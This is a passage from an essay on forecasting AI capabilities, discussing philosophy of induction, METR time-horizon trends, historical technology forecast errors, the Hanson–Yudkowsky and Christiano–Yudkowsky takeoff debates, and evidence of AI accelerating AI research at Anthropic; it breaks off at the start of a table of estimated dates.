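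Life insurance works in a similar way. The astronomer Edmond Halley published a table of death rates in 1693, well over a century before doctors accepted that germs cause disease. If 100,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of dying this year, an insurer can expect about 1,000 deaths, usually between 940 and 1,060, with almost no idea which customers will die.

Averaging across benchmarks reduces a forecaster's error much less when the errors share a cause. Suppose a forecaster is typically wrong by 10 percentage points on any one benchmark. The typical error on the average of 40 benchmarks is only about 1.6 points if the errors are independent, but about 5.6 points if they have a correlation of 0.3. Errors about AI seem to be correlated, since most forecasters have recently guessed too low on many measures at once.

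### Popper on trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for asking whether a trend's conditions will persist. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the idea that history follows laws of development (Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints key passages). For Popper, a law covers every case where certain conditions hold. If threads of a certain kind can carry only one pound, any such thread will break under two, and anyone can test this on a new thread. A trend belongs to a single stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. Marx thought that a society's means of production tend to accumulate, but Popper pointed out that this would be unlikely to continue if the population were falling rapidly.

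According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper denied that eclipse predictions show long-range forecasts to be possible in general. He argued that astronomers can predict eclipses far in advance only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, which human society is not. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, adds that even someone who knows some of a trend's conditions can never be certain of having considered them all.

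By this standard, the loss curve is closer to a law than the capability trend. Any developer with enough chips can retest a scaling law by training models under the conditions it describes, but nobody can rerun the last few years of AI development with less money to see what would have changed.

Popper also argued that no one can scientifically predict the results of their own future research, because they would then already have them. This applies to new training methods, since nobody in 2019 could have described exactly how developers would train reasoning models without inventing the method. But a forecaster can predict how fast a field will advance without predicting what it will discover, so the argument is a bigger problem for forecasts of an ability that depends on one particular discovery than for forecasts of overall progress.

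Popper was less hostile to trends than the sceptical argument is. He accepted that observing them can be useful, and advised people to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear. Such conditions are easy to imagine for AI, and include a collapse in funding or a legal limit on training runs. Popper also rejected induction, and thought that no number of successful predictions makes a theory more probable, even in astronomy. A sceptic who accepts all of his philosophy therefore can't say that forecasts of eclipses deserve more trust because past ones were correct.

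### Rival curves through the same points

Another difficulty is that the same data always fit many different patterns. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second claim implies that any emerald nobody examines before that date is blue.

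One can easily make up a grue-like forecast for AI, such as "time horizons will double every four months until 1 January 2028 and then stop growing". Every measurement to date supports this forecast as well as it supports continued doubling.

Less contrived curves cause the same problem. Suppose the best model's time horizon is 1 hour at the start, 2 hours a year later and 4 hours the year after that. Doubling every year fits these points exactly, but so does the formula h = 1 + t/2 + t²/2, where t is years since the start. After three years, doubling gives 8 hours and the formula gives 7, a difference too small to detect with METR's margins of error. After ten years, doubling gives 1,024 hours and the formula gives 56.

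Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have often used successfully in past predictions, which favours "green" over "grue". This helps less in choosing between an exponential and an S-shaped curve, because forecasters have used both successfully for other technologies.

A forecaster also has to decide which systems belong on the graph. The essay *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* points out that including programs for chess and Go, which outplayed people years ago, would flatten METR's line. It acknowledges that there are principled reasons to leave them out, since they play only games. The essay concluded that straight lines on graphs did not justify confidence in human-level AI before 2030, but its author added a note in 2026 saying they seemed to have been wrong.

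Goodman's problem also applies to patterns with known causes, because what people know about a mechanism comes from past cases too, and anyone can invent a rival theory in which the mechanism changes tomorrow. To discredit a forecast, a critic therefore needs a positive reason to take a particular rival seriously, beyond the fact that it fits the data. Ge and colleagues had such a reason for their S-shaped curve, because base models seemed to be levelling off, but newer models soon exceeded the ceiling it implied.

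### What makes an induction reasonable

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, offers a way to tell good extrapolations from bad ones. Norton compares two inferences that have the same form:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do.

Chemists can measure a few samples of bismuth and generalize to all bismuth, because samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. The same inference is unreliable for wax, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton concludes that no universal rule separates good inductions from bad ones, and that each depends on facts about its own subject.

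Models that one developer trains in the same way on the same mixture of text are rather like samples of bismuth. Krajewski and colleagues predicted benchmark scores within such a family with an average error of about two percentage points. The best AI systems of each year are more like samples of wax, because they differ in design, data and post-training. Even bismuth-like cases can bring surprises. Norton notes that sulphur, an element, has several forms with different melting points, which is why samples of an element share their properties only "generally".

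Norton writes that the relevant facts justify an induction "whether the inducing scientist is aware of them or not". If so, facts that researchers discover in 2040 could already justify a forecast made today. But this would not help a government decide which forecasts to act on now, because the government could not tell which ones were justified. It needs evidence that such facts exist, even if nobody knows exactly what they are.

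Philosophers disagree about whether people always need background knowledge of local facts to reason well from past cases. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* cites Thomas Kelly's suggestion that critics of Norton should look for cases in which people seem to reason well without it. The paper defends Norton against one such criticism.

In "The Inference to the Best Explanation" (1965), Gilbert Harman argued that we may reason from observed cases to all cases when the general claim explains our observations better than the alternatives, which always include the possibility that the sample was biased. On this view, a forecaster needs some explanation of a trend, but a rough one is enough.

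A rough explanation of the time-horizon trend is that companies keep paying for many separate improvements, and the gains add up. One alternative is that METR's choice of tasks created the trend. Another is that a single technique produced most of the growth and will soon be exhausted. Both alternatives look less likely than they did in early 2025, because the trend has continued through changes in METR's tasks and developers' growing reliance on reinforcement learning. However, the rough explanation doesn't account for why horizons double in about four months rather than twelve, so it supports a forecast of continued growth much better than a forecast of the exact rate.

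### The case for trusting an unexplained pattern

Defenders of extrapolation can put their case in premises too:

1. A pattern that has survived several changes of method does not depend on any one method.
2. The main measures of AI capability have kept rising through several changes of method.
3. Forecasters can show that they are well calibrated without explaining anything. Calibration means, for example, that events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.
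4. Well-calibrated forecasters deserve trust on further questions of the same kind.
5. Therefore, some capability forecasts can deserve trust even if nobody knows the mechanisms involved.

A trend's survival through past changes of method is a sound reason to extrapolate it, but it doesn't show that the trend will survive the next change. The past methods may all have worked because of something they shared, such as the rapid growth in training compute. A measure can also keep rising but at a different rate. METR's time horizons began to double much faster, so forecasters who relied on the old rate badly underestimated later horizons.

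Calibration is hard to establish. If a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance each, all ten may happen even though the forecaster is overconfident. Someone who is right only 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all ten right. AI progress also provides few independent tests, because one development can affect dozens of forecasts at once. Hu and colleagues' neural network was close to well calibrated, but only within a training run that was already under way. People who forecast over longer periods have mostly guessed too low.

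People have nevertheless long relied on unexplained patterns, often successfully. In the thirteenth century, English monks had a table for predicting high water at London Bridge from the age of the moon, with each day's tide 48 minutes later than the last. Isaac Newton did not explain why the moon raises tides until 1687. The table's users had a great advantage over AI forecasters because they could check the pattern against the tide twice a day and would soon have noticed any error. But they could not have learned from past tides what would happen if the river changed. When engineers removed the old bridge in the 1830s, its narrow arches no longer held back the water, and the tides upstream became larger.

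Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors learned from experience that it relieved pain. The pharmacologist John Vane did not show how it works until 1971, when he found that it blocks the production of prostaglandins. By then, its effects in millions of patients were evidence that it would help similar patients. But around 1980, researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Decades of success with adults had not shown that it was safe for these children.

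The Titius–Bode law shows how an unexplained pattern can make several correct predictions and then fail. Two German astronomers publicised it in the 1760s and 1770s. If the earth's distance from the sun is 1, the law gives the distances of the planets beyond Mercury as:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n

Venus has n = 0, Earth n = 1, Mars n = 2, and so on. The rule fitted the known planets well, but it left a gap between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers then made three discoveries that tested it:

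| Object | Year of discovery | Predicted distance | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Ceres, in the gap | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

After two successes, astronomers had some reason to expect a third from the Titius–Bode law, but it overestimated Neptune's distance by 29%. Newton's mechanics, a causal theory, did better. The mathematicians John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used it to work out where in the sky an unseen planet must be to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. An observatory in Berlin found Neptune close to Le Verrier's position, even though both men had begun their calculations by assuming roughly the distance that the Titius–Bode law gave, which was too large.

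The AI capability trend has been tested more often than the Titius–Bode law, but far less often than predictions of the tides. Each new leading model provides another measurement, but the measurements are not independent because new models usually build on earlier ones. Like the aspirin record, the trend is better evidence about cases similar to those already tested than about unfamiliar ones. Forecasters can therefore be more confident when they use it to predict next year's score on programming tasks than when they use it to predict whether models will be able to run a company.

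### Whether a known mechanism gives warning

Forecasters who don't know what causes a pattern can still get some warning that it is failing, but usually only after the failure has begun. If next year's models fall slightly below the expected line, and the following year's fall further below, forecasters can correct their estimates before the error becomes very large. Such warnings are much less useful for an ability that appears abruptly, because the first sign of it may be a model that already has it.

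Someone who knows what causes a trend can sometimes predict that it will stop holding. An engineer who understood how the old London Bridge held back the tide could have predicted the effect of removing it. Similarly, a language model's loss curve must eventually flatten because text is not fully predictable, and researchers knew this before they had measured any losses near the minimum.

But to forecast from a known mechanism, someone also has to know that it will work the same way in the new case. The philosopher Daniel Steel discussed this problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), using examples such as animal tests of poisons. Aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. To decide which animal is the better guide to humans, researchers need to know how the human body processes aflatoxin. But if they already knew everything about its effects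 on humans, they would not need the animals. Steel called this the extrapolator's circle.

His solution was to compare only the steps at which the animals and humans are likely to differ. For instance, researchers could compare how rat, mouse and human livers break down aflatoxin, without giving people cancer, though they would still need some access to human cells or tissue.

Forecasters cannot examine the mechanisms of a future AI model. The small transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied added numbers by treating them as rotations around a circle, but a model a million times larger may not do so, and researchers have found that some mechanisms differ between small and large models. To judge whether a future model will share a mechanism with existing ones, a forecaster has to extrapolate from existing models, which is what knowing the mechanism was meant to avoid.

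The same laws of physics apply in very different places. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that the gravity we feel on earth also keeps the moon in its orbit, while the known regularities of deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings. So a mechanism discovered in one small model is, for now, a much weaker basis for a forecast than a mechanism in physics. Researchers can still use it to decide what to look for in each new model.

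### Hanson and Yudkowsky on growth and its causes

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held a long public debate, later collected as a book, about whether advanced AI would change the world suddenly or gradually. Much of it concerned whether to rely on trends or causal models. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which each invention helped people make others. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve itself could become vastly more capable in a short time.

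Yudkowsky's best argument, which he illustrated with Moore's law in Hanson and Yudkowsky, was that a trend may not continue once its cause changes. The pace of chip improvement presumably depends on how fast human engineers think. If machines that think much faster take over the design work, the old doubling time is no longer a good guide, however long it has lasted. The same argument applies to METR's trend if AI systems take over much of AI research.

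Hanson's best argument was that causal models need testing too. People can invent a convincing mechanism for almost any future, so they should first check that their concepts work on familiar cases. In *Vet Abstractions*, he says his main criticism of people who discuss AI risk is that they fail to do this. He also did not assume that trends last forever. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably go through a transition in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster, instead of every 15 years.

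Yudkowsky complained that arguments from past cases often turn into "reference class tennis", a phrase that *Foom Debate, Again* quotes. Each side compares AI to whatever suits its argument, such as the industrial revolution or the evolution of human intelligence, and nothing settles which comparison is right.

A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, compared the smaller predictions both men had made along the way and judged that Hanson had probably done a little better. A commenter objected that this was too generous to Hanson, whose expectation that developers would engineer each skill separately seemed to imply that deep learning could not work. Neither a long economic record nor a detailed theory of intelligence led to clear predictions of the systems that developers built.

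### Yudkowsky and Christiano on smooth progress

The argument resumed in September 2021, when Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful before it transformed the world. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* quotes his main reason from an earlier essay, which is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. If many people are trying to build a powerful AI, and a slightly worse one would be nearly as valuable, someone will build the worse one first.

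This causal argument is about competition and investment, not about what happens inside a model. It explains why a broad trend might be smooth even when nobody understands the technology. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky claimed past events as support for his views without having predicted them, and repeatedly asked him for bets.

Yudkowsky replied that a small technical difference can have an enormous effect. Chimpanzees have most of the brain structures that humans have, but they have not built any part of a spaceship. He also gave the example of a nuclear reactor, where a small, smooth change in the average number of further neutrons each neutron causes can determine whether the reaction dies out or grows. If the average is 0.999, only about 0.005% of the original neutron count remains after 10,000 rounds. If it is 1.001, the count after 10,000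 rounds is about 22,000 times the original.

Christiano accepted that feedback could produce rapid growth, but thought that an AI able to improve itself in a day would come years after one that needed a month. The two men therefore agreed that weaker systems would come first, but disagreed about how much earlier they would come and whether they would have much effect on the world.

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky also tried to settle what had happened in the board game Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the old rate. After allowing for some complications, Christiano estimated that the successor was about ten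 years ahead of schedule. He argued that the jump was possible because few people had invested in Go before, and that AI in general was becoming an industry where such jumps would be rarer.

Yudkowsky suspected that people can nearly always find a smooth measure if they look for one afterwards. Christiano answered that the trend in Go came from a graph published before AlphaGo, but even this trend failed to predict the jump. Christiano's explanation suggests that forecasters should trust a trend less if one organisation could suddenly spend far more than everyone had spent before.

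*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* reports that AI Impacts, a research group, found ten large, well-supported jumps in 38 historical technology trends. The group had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so this is not an estimate of how common they are. A commenter who tried to correct for this put the rate at 24%, while the researcher Rohin Shah argued for perhaps 5% in the case of AI. Many of the jumps were in measures with little practical importance. For example, Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells far higher than any before it but had little military effect.

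Another participant, Rob Bensinger, thought such counts were the wrong place to start. He said people trying to judge the effect of the first nuclear weapon should have studied nuclear physics and ignored the first telescope or steam engine. Shah replied that nuclear weapons relied on entirely new physics, which was a good reason to expect a jump, and that he saw no equivalent reason to expect one in AI. Both accepted that causal knowledge can override a historical average, but they disagreed about whether anyone had enough of it.

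Late in 2021, the two main debaters, Yudkowsky and Christiano, each estimated the chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance. Christiano first said less than 4%, then suggested 8% after looking through past contest papers. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky by about a factor of two, since he had given the event twice the probability. But one result can't decide between two general views, and neither man had thought success likely. Christiano had also said at the time that there wasn't much of a trend to extrapolate.

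A plausible causal argument failed as well. Christiano expected competition to erode Nvidia's large markup on its AI chips, and was willing to bet that its shares would do worse than those of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Nvidia's shares have since done far better. Competition does tend to reduce high profits, but Christiano could not predict from this when its effect would outweigh the rapid growth in demand.

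Yudkowsky had the better argument on what matters most for new abilities. He accepted that the important jumps might all lie on smooth curves. Someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets could have learned where on the curve each ability appears. But we have watched AI develop only once, and we have not reached the later points on the curve.

### Which premises survive

The sceptical argument has different force for a broad index and for a single ability that no model has yet shown:

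| Premise | Broad index of capability | Ability that no model has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities depend on mechanisms inside the model | True, but the index combines many abilities, so no single mechanism matters much | True, and the date depends on those mechanisms |
| Nobody can say when the mechanisms will form | True, but forecasters can watch spending, chips and training methods | True, with few exceptions |
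| An unexplained pattern gives no warning of its failure | Too strong, because early errors are often small enough to correct | Mostly true, because the first sign may be the ability itself |
| Trust requires a reason to think the conditions will persist | True, and there is often such a reason in the near term | True, but there is seldom such a reason |

Forecasts of broad indices can therefore be justified even if the forecaster does not know how the models work inside. A forecaster who has checked that funding and computing power are still growing has a reason to expect next year's models to score higher. That reason is weaker if developers change their methods, if AI takes over more of the research, or if the forecast is for a precise figure.

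The conclusion mostly holds for forecasts of when a model will first show a new ability. The best evidence against it is the hint-based method of van Adrichem and colleagues, although they tested the method only on models that already existed. If the method correctly predicted several new abilities in advance, forecasters would have a reason to trust it on similar ones, even if no one could explain why it worked.

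Many abilities fall between these two cases because current models have them to a small degree. The programming problems in OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast are an example. Forecasters can predict such abilities without a full account of the mechanism, but they need a measure that can detect rare successes, and the developer has to keep the training method much the same.

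## How far a trend with an unknown cause can be extended

A trend that will probably continue for another year may be a poor guide to the next ten. Even without knowing the cause, a forecaster can estimate how quickly forecast errors will grow from the record of similar trends and how long this one has lasted. This estimate assumes that the process behind the trend stays the same, but AI systems may now be changing that process by doing part of the AI research.

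### Forecast errors for 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested trend forecasts on the costs of past technologies. They collected yearly costs for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. At each point in a record, they forecast later costs by extending the average of the previous five yearly changes. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with the real costs.

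In their simplest model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by the same amount each year, plus a random shock. The shocks have lasting effects, so after a bad year the cost does not return to the old line. The forecaster starts from the latest cost and extends the average of the last m yearly changes. If K is the typical size of a shock, estimated from those same changes, the expected squared error t years ahead is:

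K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

The t in the last brackets comes from new shocks, which add up year by year. The t²/m comes from error in the estimated rate. That error is repeated every year, so this term grows with the square of the horizon, though more past data makes it smaller. The fraction in front allows for the uncertainty in K.

METR's time-horizon record from 2019 to 2025 covers six yearly changes. With m = 6, the last brackets come to about 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 12 for six years ahead, and the fraction raises these to about 1.9 and 20. The typical error is the square root, so it is about three times as large at six years as at one. What this means in practice depends on K, as the formula shows for three of the technologies:

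| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical error one year ahead | Typical error six years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 10% | a factor of 1.2 | a factor of 2 |
| Transistors | 39% | a factor of 1.4 | a factor of 2.9 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | a factor of 3.2 | a factor of 41 |

Technologies that improved faster tended to have larger shocks, which suggests that AI may be harder to forecast. Time horizons that double every 131 days grow more than twice as fast, on a log scale, as DNA sequencing costs fell. But no technology in the data improved that quickly, and AI's record is too short to show whether its shocks are as large as this pattern suggests.

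The average squared error of real forecasts was about twice what the simplest model predicted. Farmer and Lafond matched the errors much better by assuming that good and bad years tend to come in runs. They chose the strength of this effect to fit the errors, but a single value worked for nearly every horizon up to 20 years. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast.

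The records included several sudden changes of trend, but Farmer and Lafond concluded that these were too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. This is the best evidence that people can usefully extend a technological trend without knowing its cause, provided they give a range that widens with time.

However, they chose the 53 technologies by looking at each technology's complete record, and someone living in the past could not have known which costs would keep falling. One of the 13 technologies they dropped was nuclear power, whose costs rose. They report that their basic results did not depend on which data they included, but a forecaster who picks a promising young technology should still expect larger errors than theirs.

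### Small differences in the fitted rate

Suppose the best model had a time horizon of 4.9 hours in late November 2025, which is between METR's two estimates for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast then depends mainly on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 20 hours | 270 hours |
| 131 days | 41 hours | 2,000 hours |
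| 110 days | 62 hours | 6,200 hours |

The fastest forecast is three times the slowest after 13 months and 23 times the slowest after 37 months. By the end of 2028, the forecasts range from about seven weeks of human work to about three years. An error in the starting point matters much less. Starting at 5.3 hours would raise every figure in the table by 8%.

The slowest of the three rates fits METR's whole record since 2019, while the other two fit only later models. In November 2026, METR reported a time horizon of one working week, which is closest to the middle forecast.

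The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the results METR published in January 2026. In one, a model's ability rises linearly over time, so time horizons grow exponentially. Two others allow growth to speed up, and the fourth levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well.

The average date for reaching tasks that take a person a month was September 2028 with the straight line and November 2027 with a curve whose growth accelerates. For tasks that take 125 years, the dates were July 2032 and December 2029, so the gap widened from 10 months to 31. The curve that levels off almost never reached either length. The analysis treated the human task times as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger. If leading models can now do tasks that take a person a week, and that length keeps doubling every 3.6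 months, they will reach month-long tasks in mid-2027, earlier than either average date.

Epoch AI ran a more demanding comparison of eight curve shapes. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the following months, then added the next result and repeated the process. On three of four capability measures, separate lines for models with and without reasoning predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several curves with steadily accelerating growth did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

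### A rule for a trend about which nothing is known

Scott Alexander argues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that all exponential growth eventually levels off, but that the timing cannot be predicted from that fact alone. He is replying to people who often cite it as an objection to forecasts of rapid AI progress. Forecasters have repeatedly expected other trends to end too early. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would soon stabilise, and official forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power was about to stop.

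Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. For a trend about which someone knows nothing, he recommends Lindy's law, which says that it will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The rule comes from a simple argument:

1. Suppose a trend lasts L years in total, and someone comes across it at a random moment. The share of its life that has passed is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.
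2. If the trend has lasted T years so far, that share is T/L.
3. The trend will end within the next s years if L is less than T + s, which means that T/L is greater than T/(T + s).
4. The probability of this is 1 − T/(T + s), which equals s/(T + s).

Alexander illustrates the rule with a geyser. If it last erupted 10 minutes ago, the rule gives an 86% chance that it will erupt in the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

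Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so he takes T, the trend's age so far, as 7 years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22%. The median remaining duration is seven years, meaning the trend is equally likely to last more or less than that. Alexander calls this figure the average, but the average under this rule is infinite because very long trends are common enough to make it so.

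The argument holds only if the observer arrives at a random moment and has no idea how long trends of this kind usually last. If most technological trends lasted about 15 years, for example, a trend that had lasted 14 would be more likely to end soon than the rule implies.

The start date also makes a large difference. Alexander acknowledges that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary and mentions 2017 as an alternative. Other choices are just as easy to defend:

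| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1965, when Gordon Moore described the growth in transistors on a chip | 61 years | 3% |
| 2017, Alexander's alternative date | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, the usual date for the current era of AI | 7 years | 22% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning models | 1.7 years | 54% |

A forecaster who wants to know whether computers will keep improving could reasonably use the first row. The last row is more relevant to whether time horizons will keep growing at their recent rate, because that rate began around the time of the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change of pace to April 2024 in Epoch's own index and to October 2024 in METR's time horizons. The rule provides no way to choose between these descriptions, and the choice can change the answer from 3%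 to 54%.

People also don't come across trends at random. They discuss METR's graph because it is striking, and a trend may be most striking late in its course, as share prices are near the top of a bubble. If people notice trends only in their second half, the chance of a seven-year-old trend ending within the next two years doubles to 44%. Striking trends are also more likely to have benefited from good luck, which may not continue.

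The end of a trend isn't necessarily bad for AI companies. The rule estimates when the pattern will change, not in which direction, and the last change in METR's pattern was an acceleration. The 22% chance that the trend ends therefore includes the possibility that progress speeds up.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has suggested a simpler guideline of extrapolating a trend as far forward as the data run back. This partly agrees with Lindy's law, which gives a trend an even chance of lasting that much longer. Farmer and Lafond's formula also gives it some support, because new shocks and the misjudged rate contribute equally to the squared error when t equals m, and the misjudged rate contributes more beyond that point.

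The guideline limits how far to extend a trend, but forecasts within that limit can still be imprecise. Someone with seven years of data could extend METR's trend from late 2026 to late 2033. If the trend starts at tasks that take a person one working week, a doubling time of 196 days gives tasks of about 170 years of human work by late 2033, while a doubling time of 3.6 months gives more than 200,000 years. Someone who trusts only the data since late 2024 should stop at about the end of 2028.

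### When the process behind a trend changes

Economists have studied this problem for decades because their forecasts often fail. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) argues that when forecasts fail badly, the cause is usually a structural break, a change in the process that produces the data, after which past relationships no longer hold. Shifts in the average level around which a quantity varies are especially likely to cause such failures, while a flawed model rarely does so by itself.

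In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why changes in policy can cause such breaks. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and the leading economic models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the pattern depended on how workers and firms made decisions. When inflation stays high, they come to expect it and raise wages and prices accordingly, and the drop in unemployment disappears. Lucas concluded that a pattern produced by people's decisions may fail when a policy gives them reason to decide differently.

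The trend in AI capabilities depends on people's decisions, including which abilities developers try to improve. New legislation could change those decisions and break the trend. This is a specific case of Popper's point that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it.

*Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* reports that economic models that include information about causes have not made smaller errors than simple extrapolation. This is surprising because the added information should reduce errors, and Lucas's argument seems to favour causal models over trend lines. In *On winning forecasting competitions in economics*, Clements and Hendry (1999) tried to explain the result by the combination of structural breaks and imperfect models.

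Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for many years, and an economist's model predicts that it will close half of any gap from that average each year. Then something raises the average to 6%. The model predicts 4% for the next year, halfway back to 2%. Inflation stays at 6%, but the model predicts 4% again, and it repeats this error every year until the economist changes it. Someone who predicts that each year will be like the one before misses the jump but is right every year afterwards.

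The simple method forecasts better because it drops the old average immediately, even though it contains no knowledge of the economy. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes how economists can give causal models the same advantage by rewriting them to predict changes from one period to the next, which removes the old average from the calculation.

This result is only partly reassuring for AI forecasters, because the simple method recovers quickly from a break but gives no warning of one. The method also has to use recent data. A line fitted to every METR result since 2019 is much like the economist's old average, because the slow early years keep pulling the estimate down after growth has sped up.

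Using only recent data can also increase forecast errors. For a forecast two years ahead, cutting the data from six yearly changes to two raises the bracketed part of Farmer and Lafond's formula from 2.7 to 4. In their tests, errors kept falling as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, so a long record was better for most technologies. AI is probably an exception for now, since separate trend lines for reasoning models did best in Epoch AI's comparison.

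Forecasters can sometimes use a causal argument to anticipate a slowdown that they couldn't predict from the trend line alone. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can multiply a small budget quickly, but once that budget is a large part of the total, it can't grow much faster than the total. METR's doubling time was still about 3.6 months in November 2026, with no sign of a slowdown. Growth could still slow in 2027 as predicted, or another source of progress could take over first.

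### AI research that speeds up AI research

The most important possible break in the trend is the one Yudkowsky described in 2008, in which machines take over improving machines. Outsiders now have some direct evidence about it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

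The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models.

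A one-off improvement and a faster trend can look alike at first, but they lead to very different forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting change of pace seem more likely, but outsiders can't test those models.

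METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers.

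If AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works through the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods. If compute grows at its usual rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
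2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. A two- to threefold speed-up with the same computing power therefore requires four to nine times as much work.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work. This brings the estimate to about ten times.

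Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to this figure. But the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If researchers' work counted for one third of the result and computing power for two thirds, the second step would give 8 to 27 times instead of 4 to 9.

Whether progress will keep accelerating depends on a feedback loop. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides it into three links: better AI does more research work, more work increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first link but much weaker evidence for the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. If each improvement leads to another 80% as large, the series adds up to five times the first improvement, but if each is 20% larger than the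 last, the total keeps growing until something else stops it.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had a detailed causal model of this loop, yet METR's estimate still surprised the group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calculates that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The model represented the right process but had the wrong numbers or structure, and the group has not established which.

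They responded by setting several simple extrapolations beside the causal model. Each one estimates when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
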